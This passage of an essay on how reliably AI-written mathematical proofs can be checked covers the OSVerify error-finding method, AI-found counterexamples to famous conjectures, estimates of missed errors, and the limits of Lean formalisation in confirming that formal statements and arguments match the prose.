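2. A model splits the proof in two, and each part in two again. The proposer searches each part separately, with the full proof still in view.
3. The validator receives one proposed error at a time, with the problem and the full proof. It decides whether the error is not real, minor or substantial.
4. The validator repeats this decision 16 times. The share of "substantial" verdicts is the error's score, and the proof's score is the highest score of any proposed error. OSVerify rejects the proof if that score reaches a chosen threshold.

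If the proposer lists three errors and the validator calls them substantial 2, 5 and 15 times out of 16, the proof's score is 15/16. The proposer can raise many doubtful objections because the validator should dismiss the bad ones, much as a second check removed most of the false alarms in the earlier 300-step proof example.

The design assumes that a model can confirm a flaw more easily than it can find one. Nie and colleagues tested part of this assumption with the fairly weak model gpt-oss-120b on 94 proofs of First Proof problems. When the model judged whole proofs, it scored a random invalid proof worse than a random valid one with probability 0.68. When it judged proposed errors, it rated a random substantial error more serious than a random insubstantial one with probability 0.90.

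The two figures are not fully comparable. GPT-6 Astra, not a person, decided which proposed errors were substantial, and many of the others may have been easy to dismiss. The higher figure also leaves out the work of finding the errors.

### Single verdicts, votes and OSVerify

Valid proofs of hard problems are rare, so Nie and colleagues limit the share of them a checker may reject, then measure the percentage of invalid proofs it catches (the true negative rate, or TNR). The table gives the TNR with that limit set at 5%. The votes come from 16 separate verdicts on the whole proof.

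| Checker | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, single verdict | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 votes | 38 | 69 | 36 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70 | 85 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 90 | 83 | 62 |
| GPT-5-mini, single verdict | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini, 16 votes | 58 | 83 | 43 |
| GPT-5-mini, OSVerify | 83 | 86 | 60 |

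A zero means that single verdicts rejected more than 5% of the valid proofs, so the only rule within that limit was to accept every proof.

The more invalid proofs a checker rejects, the fewer an expert has to read. If 5% of the candidates are valid, an expert without a checker reads an average of 20 proofs to find each valid one. With gpt-oss-120b's results on the First Proof problems, and with 95% of valid proofs accepted, voting reduces this to about 14 and OSVerify to about 9.

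Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 didn't raise gpt-oss-120b's TNR, which fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on the Putnam problems and stayed at 35.6% on the First Proof problems. Extra votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects a proof, but they don't help if it rejects some valid proofs more often than some invalid ones. OSVerify's advantage doesn't come from extra computation. When both methods used about 128,000 tokens per proof, OSVerify caught 86% of the invalid Putnam proofs and voting caught 41%.

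Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs on which they tested it, which makes both methods look better than they are. In a stricter test on the Putnam problems, they set the thresholds using 100 other valid proofs. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting could meet the 5% target only by accepting every proof.

Another weakness of the Putnam results is that all the valid proofs were official solutions and all the invalid ones came from models, so a checker could partly separate them by style. The trained validator, which had learned from other Putnam proofs, may have benefited most. The First Proof set mixes authors more, with 17 proofs by people and 77 by AI systems, and OSVerify's lead over voting is smaller there.

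Human labels contained errors too. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify and changed five of its 42 "valid" solutions to invalid. One of the five included the claim that if a rectangle is cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, the pieces must form parallel strips. The original annotators accepted this claim, although a rectangle across the top half with two side by side below it is an easily checked counterexample.

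### Eleven OpenAI preprints

For research papers, Nie and colleagues replaced the weak models with leading ones. They ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. Liu's *Notes* lists the preprints under the October release, names GPT-6 Astra as the model behind OSVerify, and mentions four-dimensional Kakeya sets and quantum geometric Langlands among the subjects. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision.

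The eleven were not a random sample of the release, and papers on central problems are probably longer and harder to check than the rest. If the sample had been random, one could say with 95% confidence that at least 76% of the manuscripts contain such a mistake. Even with this bias, 2.4% looks like a poor estimate of how many manuscripts need correction.

These cases don't show that most of the claimed theorems are false or lack a sound proof. A reader who wanted to know whether the main results were right would have done well to believe all eleven papers, though one who wanted to use a particular lemma might have been misled. The cases also can't show how often OSVerify raises false alarms on research papers, because Nie and colleagues don't report how many of its reported errors the experts dismissed. In a separate project, OSVerify did accept AI-written proofs of three open conjectures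 related to the Langlands program, and experts then confirmed the proofs.

Liu co-wrote the OSVerify study and helped produce the best-documented example of the tool's use, a proof of the Manin constant conjecture. The expert confirmations provide some independent support, but people who developed the tool also chose which successes to report.

### The Manin constant draft

An elliptic curve with rational coefficients can be described using another kind of curve, called a modular curve. Each of the two comes with a natural differential, an expression that can be integrated along the curve. The Manin constant is the ratio between them, and Yuri Manin conjectured that it is always 1 or −1 for the "optimal" elliptic curve in each family. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026), in *On The Manin Constant*, prove this conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years. (This is Ping Nie, not Fan Nie, the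 first author of the OSVerify study.)

An appendix records how the researchers used AI. On 3 October 2026 Ping Nie, who had never studied number theory, asked ChatGPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to solve the conjecture. The models claimed to have solved it, but the researchers found that the proof established only a weaker statement, that the constant divides another number attached to the curve. After many more prompts from Zhuoni Chi, ChatGPT-6 Pro proved the full conjecture. Ping Nie then started a new session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra, and told it that a 22-page proof existed. It produced a cleaner argument, which became the basis of the paper.

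Chi had AI models run 12 independent checks on the output of Ping Nie's agents, and none reported a mistake. Chi and colleagues name the checkers as Codex with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, while Liu's *Notes* adds Claude Fable 5.1. In both accounts, the checkers included models from two companies.

Liu then ran OSVerify with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra. It found that the draft falsely claimed that the power series L_E attached to an elliptic curve E has rational coefficients for every E over the p-adic numbers. The p-adic numbers extend the rational numbers, so a curve whose equation has p-adic coefficients need not give a series with rational coefficients. OSVerify suggested fixes for the three places that the claim affected. A further run with GPT-6 Astra found nothing else.

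The draft's error was much less serious than Kempe's. The proof needed corrections in three places, but its main argument still held. Experts marking proofs for AdvancedMathBench might have called this a recoverable error. The 12 checks wrongly reported no mistakes, but a checker that considered only whether the overall argument worked could reasonably have accepted the draft.

The case is also weak evidence that OSVerify is better than an ordinary check. Only one of the 13 checks found the error. If all 13 had been equally likely to find it, the chance that OSVerify's was the one that did would have been 1/13, or about 8%. One OSVerify run also involves many separate searches and validations, so it should be more likely to find an error than a single reading, even if the method has no other advantage.

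### Kamnitzer's conjecture

The errors in another manuscript were more serious. At the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians, Joel Kamnitzer conjectured that two differently constructed bases, the Mirković–Vilonen basis and the theta basis, are the same. A basis is a set of elements from which every element of an algebraic object can be built. Liu's *Notes* describes two rounds of checking on an AI-assisted proof by Q. Tang.

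GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

The prover and all the ordinary reviewers in this case came from OpenAI, so they may have shared blind spots. The repair may have introduced the second error. If the error was already in the first draft, OSVerify also missed it once.

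### What twelve clean checks are worth

Suppose each check of a flawed proof has a 30% chance of finding the flaw. If the checks are independent, 12 checks would all miss it with probability 0.7¹², or about 1.4%, so 12 clean reports would be strong evidence that the proof is valid.

Now suppose that one flaw in five is invisible to every check, perhaps because the models share a mistaken belief or the prompt never leads them to examine that kind of step. The checks find each of the other flaws 30% of the time, as before. The chance that all 12 miss a flaw is then

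0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7¹² ≈ 21%

| Checks | Flaws missed if every flaw is visible | Flaws missed if one in five is invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 76% |
| 4 | 24% | 39% |
| 12 | 1.4% | 21% |
| 24 | 0.02% | 20% |

In the second case, the first few checks are worth running, but repeating them can never bring the miss rate below 20%. A flaw that 12 checks have missed has a 95% chance of being invisible to that kind of check, so a thirteenth has less than a 2% chance of finding it. A different kind of check may do much better.

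Nobody knows the detection rate for the flaw in the Manin draft. Twelve checks missed it, but a flaw that each independent check finds 22% of the time would still survive all 12 about 5% of the time. The case also became known because the ordinary checks had failed, and drafts in which the first or second check found the error make less interesting examples.

### Is checking hard, or are ordinary prompts poor?

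These failures may have occurred because asking a model whether a proof is correct is a poor way to use it. Two results support this explanation. OSVerify outperformed voting with the same model and the same amount of computation, and an older model with a better procedure found what newer models had missed in the Manin draft.

OSVerify's validator also improved two other checking methods. On Hard2Verify, with no valid proof rejected, adding the validator raised the TNR of a method in which several models debate from 71% to 81%, and that of a method that checks a proof in self-contained blocks from 0% to 93%. The second method had presumably been raising false alarms that the validator could dismiss. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* also reports that a change of procedure exposed flaws that ordinary checkers kept accepting. It cautions that its agent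 can still be fooled when the agent oversimplifies a complicated theorem found on the web.

But better procedures still miss errors. On Hard2Verify, when the proposer suggested a real error in an invalid proof, the untrained validator nearly always confirmed one. About 15% of the invalid proofs still passed because the proposer never found the flaw. Searching smaller pieces of the proofs gave little further improvement. On the First Proof problems, even the trained version accepted 38% of the invalid proofs. Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak models in these tests, so a leading model should find more errors, though errors by leading provers may also be harder to find.

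Thorough checking also takes substantial computation. OpenAI estimates that each of its October results took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Liu's *Notes* estimates that OSVerify takes one to five hours to check a paper or proof. An hour of one service may use much more computation than an hour of another, and OpenAI's average may leave out the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Still, the figures suggest that carefully checking a research manuscript can take a substantial fraction of the effort of writing it.

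Poor prompts therefore explain part of the problem, and fixing them is easier than finding every step that needs closer checking. OSVerify's second report on the Manin proof found no errors, which is better evidence than another ordinary check would have been. How much better depends on how often OSVerify misses errors in research papers. That rate can't be measured from the eleven preprints, because nobody has a complete list of their errors.

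## Refutations: when a flaw or counterexample is easy to confirm

Experts needed to examine only particular places in each paper to confirm the mistakes that OSVerify reported in OpenAI's eleven preprints. A counterexample can be even easier to confirm, as Heawood's map was, because the reader can ignore how it was found. But some refutations need far more checking than others, as two 2026 disproofs of famous conjectures show.

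### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn n complex numbers into n others. The Jacobian determinant of such a map, calculated from its derivatives, describes how the map stretches space near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map has a local inverse. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse, so it never sends two points to the same place.

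On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. The map is F(x, y, z) = (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Two calculations confirm it. One shows that F sends different points to the same place, and takes a few minutes by hand.

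| Point | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

The other calculation shows that the determinant is −2 at every point. There are infinitely many points, but the determinant is a polynomial, so it is enough to multiply it out and see that everything except the constant cancels. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), a post on his blog, Terence Tao calls this verification extremely quick, although the cancellation looks like a miracle. The determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them have to vanish. Each component of the map has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search was unlikely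 to succeed. (The post gives the first number as 1,299, a slip that anyone can confirm by working out 21 × 20 × 19 / 6 − 1.)

In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) explains the cancellation by building the map in stages, each of which multiplies the determinant by a factor.

| Stage | Factor |
|---|---|
| (x, y, z) → (x, xy, x²z) | x³ |
| → (x, γ, u), where γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z and u = 1 + xy | 1 |
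| → (x, γ, w), where w = γu | γ |
| → (C, P, Q), where C = γx, P = −3w² + 4w + 2γ and Q = −w³ + w² + γw | 2γ² |
| → (C, P/C, Q/C²) | 1/(γx)³ |

The factors multiply to 2, and F lists the three results in reverse order, which changes the sign and gives −2. The last stage divides by γx, so the calculation covers only points where γx isn't zero, but a polynomial that equals −2 at all of those points equals −2 everywhere. F repeats values because the fourth stage sends each position on a tangent line of a certain curve to a point in the plane, and a typical point lies on three of those tangent lines.

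The counterexample can be checked without this explanation. The journalist Eva Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the result had been verified by the next morning in London. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). After the nine derivatives were established, their proof that the determinant is −2 took only three short commands. They also extended the result to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

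*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) reports a smaller example. A 2015 conjecture concerned an algorithm that gives each arriving item to the buyer who gains most from it. The conjecture compared the effect of moving an item to the end of the queue with that of adding a copy there. Gemini found a counterexample with three items and two buyers. To check it, a reader runs the algorithm on all six orders of the items and compares two averages. The conjecture requires the first to be no larger than the second, but they are 20.43 and 20.30.

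### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A suitably scaled square grid has slightly more than n such pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0 the number is at most n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026.

No single arrangement of points could have refuted the conjecture, because the conjecture allows exceptions when n is small. A refutation needs a fixed ε and infinitely many arrangements, each with more than n^(1+ε) unit distances. Nobody can check infinitely many arrangements one by one, so a refutation also needs a proof that covers them all.

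Nine mathematicians verified the model's argument and published a simpler version, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. It generalises the square grid, whose points are the complex numbers a + bi with a and b whole:

1. Replace the grid with elements of a *number field*, a larger system of numbers. Each element corresponds to f complex numbers at once, one for each of f ways of placing the field in the complex plane.
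2. Find a large set U of elements that have absolute value 1 in all f placements. A counting argument gives at least (k + 1)^f / h of them, where k is a number the author of the proof can choose and h is the field's *class number*, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails.
3. Collect the elements, with a suitable fixed denominator, that lie within a fixed distance of a centre in every placement. Adding a member of U to one of them gives a point exactly 1 away, which usually also belongs to the collection if the distance is large.
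4. Use an infinite sequence of fields in which f grows but h is at most r^(2f) for a fixed number r. The set U then has at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f members, and a large enough k gives the required number of unit distances.

Theorems that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s imply that suitable fields exist. With one explicit choice of fields, the exponent is about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. At that exponent, n^(1+ε) stays below 2n until n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, so counting pairs could never confirm the result. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that Will Sawin has since raised the exponent to 1.014114.

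How hard the disproof was to check depended on the reader's background. Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, soon became convinced it was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who works in combinatorics, lacked the background for a detailed assessment. Victor Wang thought checking went fairly smoothly because the argument takes only a few pages for someone with graduate-level algebraic number theory. He thought people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Formal versions are much longer. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes one that takes 14,831 lines of the proof language Lean and assumes two earlier theorems. Another takes roughly 33,000 lines.

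Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts like those who studied the model's solution would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one. If she is right, finding this disproof would have taken them about as much work as checking it, once they knew to look for one. But Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample and failed, and he warns that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was. Wood's claim is hard to test now that the experts know the answer.

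Gowers proposes measuring how hard a proof is to find by the hints an expert would need. If an expert could reconstruct the proof in time t after receiving hints that take k bits to write down, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because an expert without the hints could search through all 2ᵏ possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, though Gowers would count it as more because most people thought the conjecture was true. Gowers guesses that an expert would have needed only a fairly short sequence of hints for this disproof. By this measure, a proof that needs few hints may not be much harder to find than to check, even if nobody found it for 80 years.

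### A flaw in a cryptography preprint

A refutation can also point to a bad step without giving a counterexample. In December 2025 the cryptographers Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev posted a preprint claiming to build SNARGs for every problem in NP from one standard assumption, that a problem called "learning with errors" is hard to solve. SNARGs are very short proofs that let a computer confirm a claim without doing the full computation behind it.

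In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, Guan, Yogev and David Woodruff describe how researchers at Google gave the preprint to an internal model. The researchers prompted the model to write a review, check that review for mistakes and invented objections, and revise it. The model then criticized the revised review again before writing its final version.

The model found a mismatch between a definition and the construction that was supposed to satisfy it. The construction turns a long proof into a short digest, which the preprint calls a shadow. Under the definition, if two valid proofs agree on the part being inspected, they must have the same shadow for every choice of the random values used to make it. The construction guaranteed this only with high probability.

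The difference matters because attackers can look for bad random values. If only one value in 2¹⁰⁰ is bad, an honest user will almost certainly never encounter it, but the security proof has to rule out an attacker who finds it. Such an attacker might be able to forge a proof of a false claim.

A reader can confirm the mismatch by comparing two passages. To decide whether it breaks the main theorem, the reader also has to understand how the security proof uses the definition. Two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, reviewed the preprint and the model's report and judged the flaw fatal. They also noted that the model had raised other, less relevant objections, which somebody had to read and set aside.

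Guan and Yogev helped write the account, which shows that they accepted the finding, and they revised the preprint. The version of 27 September 2026, now titled *Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025), no longer claims to need only the one standard assumption. It also assumes a special kind of commitment scheme, a tool for fixing data in advance without sending all of it. So far, Guan and Yogev can build this kind of scheme only from strong assumptions. The flaw may not be the reason for this change, since the model's objection was about the shadows.

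### A counterexample to the wrong formula

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, describe an objection that turned out to be mistaken. It concerned one of ten results that OpenAI had announced on 1 August 2026. A lemma about playing many rounds of a quantum game at once has the condition

(1 / (n − |D|)) × Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ, summed over the rounds i that are not in D

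Here Wᵢ means success in round i, W̄ᵢ means failure in round i, and W_D means success in every round in the set D. The condition is therefore that the average chance of *failure* in the remaining rounds exceeds δ. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar over Wᵢ, so the auditors' version referred to the chance of *success*. If the chance of success in each remaining round is 90% and δ is 0.2, the altered condition holds but the real one doesn't.

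The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and could even support a counterexample to it. Rechecking the counterexample's arithmetic or giving the same extracted text to several other models wouldn't have exposed the mistake. The auditors withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset manuscript.

An objection that a proof leaves too much out can be harder to settle, because somebody has to supply the missing steps. Two reviewers assessed OpenAI's proof of an inequality known as Ehrhart's volume conjecture, and neither confirmed an error. One asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major revisions because several steps were too compressed to verify.

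### Accurate flags and missed errors

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five flags were real. One was in a proof in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper. A co-author had already noticed it, and the theorem still seems to hold. Some of the other flags were counterexamples to published theorems. Castillo-Ramirez writes that checking a specific flag can take a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

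Five correct flags out of five is encouraging, but a checker whose flags are right only 55% of the time would do as well about one time in twenty. The result also doesn't show how many errors the AI missed. Two different fractions are involved:

accuracy of flags = real errors flagged / all flags

share of errors found = real errors flagged / (real errors flagged + errors missed)

Missed errors don't appear in the first fraction, so it can be 100% no matter how many there are. Suppose Castillo-Ramirez checked 36 papers. If only the five flagged papers contained errors, the AI found every faulty paper. If a third of the 36 contained errors, which is Lamport's rough estimate for refereed papers, the AI found five of the twelve faulty papers. Castillo-Ramirez acknowledges that the number of missed errors is unknown.

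*AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, a study of Euclid's *Elements*, has a larger sample of flags but the same limitation. An AI judge assessed 1,395 proofs by Claude Opus 4.6, three for each of the 465 propositions. It flagged 29 proofs, and two experts, both co-authors of the study, confirmed errors in 26. The three false flags were on proofs of two propositions about square numbers. The judge had compared these proofs with a standard translation that also proves the result for cubes, and wrongly objected that the cube case was missing.

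The experts read only 18 of the more than 1,300 proofs that the judge had not flagged. All 18 came from a group of 371 that took a different route from the standard one. The experts found no errors in the 18, but with such a small sample, up to about 55 of the 371 could still contain errors, at 95% confidence. If 55 did, the judge would have caught only about a third of the errors in the flagged proofs and this group combined. The experts checked none of the nearly 1,000 other unflagged proofs.

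The judge's instructions also made its flags more likely to be accurate. It had to give proofs the benefit of the doubt and could record an error only after writing a convincing justification. It accepted 64 proofs without examining their reasoning, because they cited exactly the same earlier results as the standard proofs. These rules may also let errors through. The study's finding that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made no errors rests on the same automatic checks, without expert review.

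One way to measure missed errors is to test a checker on proofs whose errors are already known, as the grading studies did. When nobody has a complete list of errors, comparing what two checkers find gives an estimate of how many they missed. Suppose one finds 10 errors, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second checker found 4 of the first one's 10 errors, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the errors, there are 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. The two checkers found 14 different errors between them, so they missed 6. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate will be too low if both checkers tend to miss the same errors.

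## Moving the check into a proof assistant

A reader who checks a prose proof has to work out the steps it leaves out. A proof assistant such as Lean requires the prover to supply those steps, and a small program called the *kernel* then tests every step against fixed rules. The prover can find the steps by any method, including a language model or a long automated search, because the kernel checks only the result.

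A prover could still cheat by adding assumptions. In Lean, the keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof and lets the rest of a file compile, and a user can declare any statement to be an axiom. Anyone who declared the Riemann hypothesis an axiom could "prove" it in one line. Such cheating is easy to catch because a standard command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any use of "sorry".

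The kernel should reject every invalid formal proof, giving it a true negative rate of essentially 100%. A model can therefore submit thousands of failed attempts without the risk that a flawed one eventually gets through, as one could with Aletheia's checker. But the kernel can't accept a valid prose proof until somebody translates it into formal language.

### Translating prose into Lean

Translation is itself a generation task, because the translator has to find the steps that the prose leaves out. This used to take people months or years, but by the autumn of 2026 a model could sometimes do it in a day.

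One example is OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. It says that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a very short time, so at a typical moment they are much less focused than at their sharpest. It implies two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. People had proved it only in two dimensions. 杨 (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI obtained a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026 and completed the Lean version the next day.

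OpenAI released the prose and Lean versions together on 26 October. The dates show that translating a proof need not delay publication for long, but they don't show that translating this one was easier than finding it, since that depends on how much computation each took. To rely on the Lean version, a reader has to confirm that its definitions and conditions match Sogge's conjecture, and check whether the code also proves the implications for the other two conjectures.

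According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, Tao posted on 21 June 2026 that AI was completing almost every formalisation task in one of his number theory projects within hours. Only weeks earlier, expert volunteers had needed weeks for similar tasks. But the AI-written proofs were hundreds of lines longer than human ones and often poorly organised, so reading and tidying them had become the bottleneck.

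Larger translations followed. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September a team of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines. By November, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. Translation can therefore expose errors in prose proofs, provided the translator reports what it had to repair.

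Many AI-written proofs still have no formal version. Leech and colleagues count 42% of OpenAI's October results as having complete Lean proofs, which would be about 156 of the 372, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. A missing Lean proof is only weak evidence of an error, since the translator may have failed or Lean's library may lack the necessary definitions.

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, show how much the library matters. They took 207 papers that this leading journal published between 2020 and mid-2026, and rated how hard it would be to state each main theorem in Lean. Over ten months they wrote 50 of the statements by hand, but none of the 74 in the two hardest categories. By 2 October, about six weeks after they published the statements as a challenge, AI systems had produced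 accepted proofs for 40 of the 50, or 19% of the 207 main theorems.

### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Browning and colleagues had mathematicians with Lean experience review all 50 statements, then ran three audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the reviewed statements. Another 7 were faithful to the published theorem, but the theorem was false as published because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem gives a positive number an upper bound that includes the logarithm of a certain size. If the size is 1, the logarithm is 0 and so is the bound, but the number is still positive.

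FormalConjectures, a much larger collection, contained 3,604 formal statements on 2 October and had received 511 corrections to misformalised ones. That would be 14% of the statements if each correction concerned a different one, but some may have needed several corrections, and others may contain undiscovered errors.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because it is harder to notice. If a missing assumption makes the statement false, nobody can prove it in Lean, and the failure may lead somebody to the mistake. But a prover can succeed on a statement that is too easy without solving the intended problem. For example, a theorem about all even primes greater than 2 is trivially true because no such primes exist.

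This matters most for hard problems. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements are too easy, the other 950 are faithful, and a prover succeeds on 80% of the easy ones. The table shows how many of its proofs would prove the wrong statement.

| Success rate on faithful statements | Faithful statements proved | Too-easy statements proved | Share of proofs that prove the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 40 | 8% |
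| 10% | 95 | 40 | 30% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 40 | 81% |

The kernel makes no mistakes in this example. The base rate matters again, but now for statements instead of proofs.

Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading a proof. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts takes 199 pages to prove a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement of this result is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a trick. But when they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in general matched the original problems.

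*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that links each assumption of a Lean theorem to the matching phrase in the paper, so an author can check that the two match without reading the Lean proofs. In one paper on neural causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two minor ones that could not be repaired. LeanTrail, the system in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), uses ordinary programs to check whether a Lean proof is complete, but a language model judges whether the statement matches the paper. The model can make the same kinds of errors here as when it judges other prose, although the text is much shorter.

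A formal theorem may also cover only part of what a paper claims. In early December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the papers also claim that infinitely many exist.

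### What Lean checked in the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, led to a dispute about how much its Lean proof confirms. According to *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), the theorem is that for every viscosity, some smooth force makes the speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem asks for a proof of any one of four statements. According to *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), OpenAI's theorem proves the two that allow an outside force, and the two without one were still open in September. Scientific American wrote that Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness", which is fair for the theorem OpenAI proved but doesn't apply to the two statements without an outside force.

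The more technical dispute is about whether the Lean proof also supports the argument in OpenAI's manuscript. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that it doesn't, because an AI translator can replace the argument with a different one. They begin with a simple case, the true theorem that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1

ChatGPT-6 was asked for a Lean version of a false proof that factorises an expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorisation is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT-6 used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the formal proof as valid even though the prose proof was still wrong.

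The usual procedure encourages such replacements. A model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the theorem, but the kernel does not compare the reasoning with that of the prose proof. If the prose proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues identify two places where OpenAI's Lean proof differs from its manuscript. One is a lemma that reverses a derivative taken in a fixed direction. To bound m derivatives of the output, the manuscript uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. Using m + 4 leaves a sum over pairs of whole numbers, with terms that shrink like 1/r³ at distance r from zero. The number of pairs at that distance grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The extra derivative in the Lean proof makes the terms shrink like 1/r⁴, which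 is faster than necessary.

The other difference is in an estimate involving pressure. The manuscript uses a published theorem about certain integral operators, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about those operators and gets a different bound.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that either passage in the manuscript is wrong. In the lemma about derivatives, the manuscript's sum converges, and the function has derivatives of every order, so requiring one more derivative does little harm. But they are right in their main point, that the Lean proof establishes the theorem without certifying the manuscript. A mathematician who wanted to reuse the manuscript's stronger lemma would still have to check it.

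Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. For example, the phrase "the smallest solution of this equation" makes sense only if the equation has a solution, and no algorithm can decide this for every equation in whole numbers. Like P ≠ NP, this is a claim about the worst case, and it doesn't show that any particular manuscript is hard to compare with its Lean version. When they asked ChatGPT-6 about each of the two passages, it listed the discrepancies in just over three minutes. But they had told it where to look, and they describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming.

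*Unit* (2026) recommends a closer translation, in which each concept in the prose has its own formal definition and each lemma its own formal statement, so that a reader can compare them one by one. This requires longer, more detailed prose than mathematicians usually write. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) scores, from 0 to 5, how much of a textbook proof's argument appears in the Lean version. Another approach is to check only selected steps of a prose proof in Lean. According to *FaithSieve*, such a check is strong evidence only if the formal statement means the same as the prose and the check tests the same inference.

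### Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true

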